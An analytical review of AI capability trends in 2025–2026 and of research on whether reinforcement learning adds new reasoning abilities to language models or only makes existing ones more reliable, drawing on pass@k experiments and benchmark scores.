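Greater pre-training compute is unlikely to explain the progress of 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 2 points above the trend for models without long reasoning. Five months later, GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher despite less estimated pre-training compute. Better pre-training data may have helped GPT-5.

Larger models seem to have mattered again in 2026. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. If Mythos and Fable are several times the size of Opus, that gap is a reasonable first estimate of how much a larger base model can add, although Anthropic may also have given Fable more RL.

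Companies' public statements don't establish how they divided their work between RL and other training. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August, it mentioned a large increase in training compute for coding but didn't say how much of it was for RL. The model scored 0.8 points higher than version 1.1 on the index, a difference too small for the index to measure reliably. The index also covers abilities other than coding, so a real gain in coding could easily fail to show up in the total score.

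### Longer and more expensive answers

OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power for each answer, set many of the recent records on the ECI. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. The advantage grew to 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

The record rose by 11.7 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI's standard models improved by 8.7 points over the same period, or about 12 points a year. About a quarter of the record's rise therefore came from the extra inference compute in Pro models. Inference compute's share could be higher, because the standard models may also have started using more tokens.

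A top score can now take a lot of computing power. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens to complete the company's own set of benchmarks, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

However, more inference can't explain all of the gains. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 beat earlier models at every price on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software engineering, so the model itself had improved. But this comparison can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of RL.

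### Training tasks, algorithms and tools

The pattern of progress across subjects is the best evidence that RL as a method mattered. Wiblin reports that METR and others found that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is feedback density, or how much information a model gets about whether it is succeeding. RL needs such feedback, whereas larger pre-training runs or general AI assistance with research should improve a wider range of abilities. But companies also put the most effort into coding, because it is profitable and helps their own research, so the effects of RL and of this extra effort are hard to separate.

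The same pattern suggests that the choice of training tasks matters as well as the amount of compute. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The companies' choices of training tasks could explain why one model leads in mathematics and the other in software, which their total RL compute alone couldn't.

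The lack of tools on WeirdML could explain why progress there didn't accelerate, but the tasks used in RL could explain it equally well. Running the same models on WeirdML with tools would help separate the two explanations. Some of the progress clearly didn't require tools. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry using an ordinary chain of thought and no mathematical software.

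### AI help with research

AI help came too late to have started the acceleration. The faster trend began in 2024, more than a year before programmers found that they could leave large projects to coding agents.

AI help with coding and research may have helped to sustain faster progress in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each member of staff was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction than researchers had taken in 64% of cases where they thought in hindsight that they had taken a wrong turn, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged whether its suggestions were better.

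More code does not lead directly to faster progress, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily during the two months in which the company's progress returned to its earlier rate. This is evidence against AI help having sped up progress much by mid-2026, though two months is a short time for better research to improve a model. AI help may also have made up for problems that were getting harder.

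### Verdicts

The forecasts of sustained gains were right about the pace of progress. Scores on the ECI rose as fast after GPT-5 as before it, and the highest scores of November 2026 were above the trend. You's view that o3 had not reached the ceiling of capability proved right within months. Greenblatt's forecast of a 170-day doubling time was about right or somewhat too cautious.

The optimists have a weaker case that more RL compute caused those gains. RL probably explains a large part of the progress since 2024, given that the gains are largest where RL works best and companies have improved models quickly without changing the base model. But RL's contribution may not all have come from more compute. DeepSeek's models appear to have improved far more between R1 and V3.2 than the extra compute would predict, and larger base models and longer answers both contributed to the records of 2026.

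The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, at least 15 months after xAI reached parity in chip-hours. But Josh You had said only that progress "may slow down", and that better data and algorithms could prevent it, so the prediction was too tentative to count as a clear miss. The forecast's condition may not have been met either, because no leading company has shown that its RL reached parity in FLOP.

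Ord's forecast covered only the gains from scaling RL compute, so continued progress from a mixture of causes doesn't refute it. Readers who took the forecast as a reason to expect slower AI progress in 2026 were wrong.

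## Whether RL only brings out what the base model could already do

Sceptics forecast that gains from more RL would soon run out because, they argued, RL adds no new abilities to those of the base model. This elicitation claim could be true and the forecast still wrong, so the two need separate evidence.

### The experiments behind the claim

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, along with versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and mathematics problems with images. They usually sampled 128 attempts at each mathematics problem, and up to 1,024 at each problem from the hardest contests.

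The models trained with RL solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it on 821 held-out problems as training went on.

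| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but its coverage shrank by five points. The base and RL models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL version solved.

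Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues were more careful than many who cited them. They described the limits of "current" methods and left open whether much larger RL runs, or training over many turns of interaction with an environment, would change the result.

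### How solid the crossovers are

A base model's curve can cross above the RL model's curve by chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) developed a stricter test that requires good evidence that the RL model leads early and the base model leads later. Of nine public RL models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine.

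The token limit affects the result because base models often need more tokens to reach an answer. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one model ran out in 31% of its attempts before RL and 12% after, and the curves for the two versions did not cross. The curves did cross when the limit was raised to 32,000 tokens on the same 1,000 problems.

Chen Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two RL models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model between 11 and 63 attempts, but two models with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss. In four GRPO runs on a small base model, the trained models fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Small models therefore do lose coverage, but the loss is less general than the first results suggested.

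In the same data, the effect of RL varied across hard problems. Before RL, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Most hard problems became easier, and the loss came from the 2–3% of previously solved problems on which the model settled on a single wrong answer.

### ProRL and longer training

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They used their method, ProRL, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the training, which used about 136,000 problems and 16,000 GPU-hours.

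Over a long run, the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model can eventually block further learning. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia therefore periodically replaced that copy with the current model and continued training. First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. They concluded that prolonged RL could expand what a model can solve, especially on tasks where the starting model did badly.

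*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later study with four of the same authors, tested this with far more attempts, sampling up to 8,192 for each mathematics problem and 16,384 for each logic puzzle.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring, hard version | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
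| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. But across all 3,404 questions, it solved 36 that the starting model had missed and missed 163 that the starting model had solved. A second version, which Nvidia trained for longer, gained 48 and lost 175. Both versions had a net loss of 127 questions, so the extra training did not change overall coverage.

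Larger models lost less after RL. Out of 2,950 questions, a model with 14 billion weights could solve 8 that it couldn't before, and could no longer solve 23 that it previously could. But larger models also solve most of these questions before RL, which leaves them less to gain.

Liu and colleagues were right that long RL runs can enable a model to solve new problems, but the model lost the ability to solve more than three problems for each new one it could solve. ProRL is also an imperfect test of whether RL only brings out existing abilities, because its starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Some of that model's abilities before ProRL therefore came indirectly from R1's RL.

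### Gains and losses in the same model

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both effects in a single model. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematics problems as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from their scaling experiments, and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

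On BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes across a grid, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, although its training had included no such puzzles. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, but its pass@1 fell.

Small changes in the setup could determine whether RL raised or lowered coverage. On a set of programming contests, coverage moved in opposite directions for the Qwen model trained only on mathematics and the version also trained on a smaller set of programming problems. On the 2025 AIME, the same training moved coverage in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma. A result from one model and one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to RL in general.

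The researchers also found that RL made the Qwen model's methods less varied. They took 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the RL model to each of 240 questions, and used a language model to group the responses by main method, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The base model used an average of 3.24 methods per question, and the RL model used 2.66.

Of the RL model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For example, one programming task was to find occurrences of one pattern close to occurrences of another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared the occurrences pair by pair, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

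### What a finite sample can't rule out

A route missing from 16 responses may still be one that the base model uses. If it uses a route with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* responses contains it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the base model uses a route in 5% of its responses, a set of 16 responses has a 44% chance of missing it. A second set of 16 would therefore also contain some routes missing from the first. The 12.7% is best read as an upper limit on the share of responses with routes that are new to the model.

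The same formula gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a run of failures.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

In the binary search example, the base model may have used that method in as many as 17% of its responses. RL raised the share to 69%, at least a fourfold increase, but the sample doesn't establish that the base model never used the method.

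In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) checked how often abilities that seemed new after RL held up under more sampling. Yang compared 20 public RL models with their starting models, at eight attempts per problem. In one group of 121 cases, only the RL model had solved a given physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting models solved the problem in 87 of these cases. In another 22, the difference between the two models disappeared when Yang generated new answers, and in 9 the models' answers differed only in form. The remaining 3 held up as new abilities. A second group of 23 cases added 2 more, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%.

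Taken literally, the claim that RL only brings out what the base model could already do can't be false. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so it gives every correct answer some probability too. The same is true of a model with random weights, which nobody would say can prove theorems. The claim is meaningful only if it includes a number of attempts within which the base model should succeed.

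RL can help a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts without creating new strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose only one strategy works, and the base model chooses it about once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the strategy 20 times as common, the chance rises to 87%. The base model would have been of little use to someone who needed the problem solved, though a sceptic could still say it had the ability all along.

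### Problems the base model never solved

The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. Before RL, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, but it solved all of them after RL in several stages.

The test set had 100 puzzles, so the starting model failed at least 12,800 times, and its average success rate was very unlikely to be above 0.023%. At that rate it would solve at most 37% of the puzzles within 2,000 attempts each, whereas the trained model solved them all. This can be called elicitation only if something the model might do once in several thousand attempts counts as an ability.

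*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why such results differ from those on standard mathematics. In controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were slightly beyond what the model could do reliably. Base models are trained on a great deal of contest mathematics, so RL has little room to extend what they can solve on those tests, and much more room on puzzles in an unfamiliar format.

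Some of the lost coverage also comes from the way developers usually run RL. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that a problem solved in one of eight training attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%. At that rate, the model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on it can raise pass@1 but hardly pass@256. That training may also cause the model to lose rare methods that other problems need.

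Researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it had solved before. The researchers then trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

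GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave every wrong answer a negative reward, which could teach the model what to avoid. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30, and matched or slightly exceeded the base model on three other benchmarks. However, it usually lost some of the gain in pass@1. The results are mainly useful as evidence that RL doesn't inevitably shrink coverage.

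The results may be different again for agents that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The RL model and the base model did about equally well on these questions with one attempt, but the RL model's lead grew with more attempts, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

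When each model had 64 attempts per problem, the RL model solved five of the 100 problems that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved fewer problems within its allotted attempts than the base model did, which makes it less likely that the RL model's gain came just from seeing the questions.

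The claim that RL adds no new abilities therefore fairly describes most published RL on mathematics and programming with small models, but is wrong as a general rule. RL mostly makes these models more reliable at problems they could already solve, though it often leaves them unable to solve a few of those problems. On tasks that pre-training covered poorly, RL can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding regularly.

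### How much reliability alone is worth

Even if RL only made models more reliable, the gains could be very large. The table shows a model's chance of finishing a task that any mistake would ruin, like the 50-step project described earlier, assuming its errors are independent.

| Steps in the task | 90% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% |
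| 200 | About 1 in 1.4 billion | 13% |

On the 50-step task, the more reliable model is more than 100 times as likely to finish in a single attempt. The measure Yue and colleagues used would show almost no gain, because the less reliable model also has a 99% chance of finishing at least once in 1,000 attempts. But the difference matters to an employer who wants the task done once and can't check 1,000 results.

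On the 200-step task, a pass@k test cannot distinguish greater reliability from a new ability. The less reliable model would not succeed within any practical number of attempts, so the other model would appear to have gained a new ability, even though it only makes fewer mistakes on steps that both models can do.

The number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete. On the same simple assumptions, the rise in METR's time horizon from 39 minutes for o1 to 203 minutes for GPT-5 would require only that errors become about a fifth as frequent. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the calculation is a rough guide to how much a lower error rate could extend the time horizon and doesn't describe what OpenAI's models learned.

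There is some direct evidence that RL makes models more reliable at individual steps. Shan Yang picked physics problems that the starting model solved only occasionally and the RL model solved more often. A language model identified the step that made the difference, and a second reader looked for it in the starting model's other attempts. The starting model had written all 26 of these steps at least once. On 17 of the 26 problems, it had also written the step in wrong answers but failed to follow it through.

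### Whether the ceiling is close

If the base model's coverage is a ceiling for RL, the forecast for further gains depends on how far below it the trained models are. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the trained model solved 28.3% of held-out problems on its first attempt, while the base model solved 69.1% at least once in 256 attempts. All six RL algorithms they tried left a gap of more than 40 points. The practical ceiling is somewhat lower than the base model's coverage, since some of its correct answers are lucky, but RL still had a lot of room to improve first-attempt accuracy.

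Training can stop raising accuracy well before the model reliably solves the problems its base model could solve in many attempts. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on new problems stopped improving at about 72% after five passes through the training set, although the base model could solve 96% of the same problems within 256 attempts. Over the next 15 passes, the model improved only on its training problems, because it had overfitted to that set of about 7,500. Developers can fix this by using more varied problems or stopping training earlier.

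Some trained models may already solve more problems on the first attempt than their base models solve in thousands of attempts. The Manufactoria model probably does, given the estimate of 37% for its starting model. The Qwen model on BoxNet does not, since its pass@1 is 9.9%, well below the 34% its base model solves in 1,024 attempts.

### Frontier models and the missing test

Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that scaling up RL lets models do tasks that earlier ones could not do "with any amount of test-time compute", and gave many of METR's tasks as examples. If RL caused the improvement, this is strong evidence against the claim that RL never enables models to do new tasks. But the later models often have different base models too, and the 200-step example shows that fewer errors alone could produce the same result.

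A similar question applies to the new mathematical proofs of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, and it could not have recalled the argument from its pre-training text because nobody had found one. RL may still have only brought out what the base model could already do, since the base model might have known all the techniques and had a tiny chance of combining them correctly. But the proof doesn't show that the base model had any useful chance of finding it.

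To settle the question, someone would have to give the base model the same problem thousands of times, with enough tokens for a full argument, and check the results. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI haven't released the base models of their reasoning models. Meta reported that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose during RL, but this doesn't settle the question either, since 16 attempts are often too few for a base model to catch up with the RL-trained one.

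The public experiments are also much smaller than the AI companies' training runs. ProRL used 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips could run that many in about five minutes. The public studies of 2026 used models with at most 32 billion weights, and none tested RL at close to the scale of Grok 4. DeepSeek has published the weights of both R1-Zero and its base model, so researchers with enough chips could at least run the test on a much larger model.

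The forecast that gains from RL would soon run out has been wrong so far. More than a year after Greenblatt raised the possibility, DeepSeek was still getting a large improvement from further training on what appears to be the same base model. Some of that improvement may have come from methods other than RL, and each base model may still have a ceiling. But even if RL only brings out what the base model could already do, it doesn't follow that gains will soon run out. A model that can solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts can improve a great deal before it solves the problem every time, and developers can train a better base model before then.
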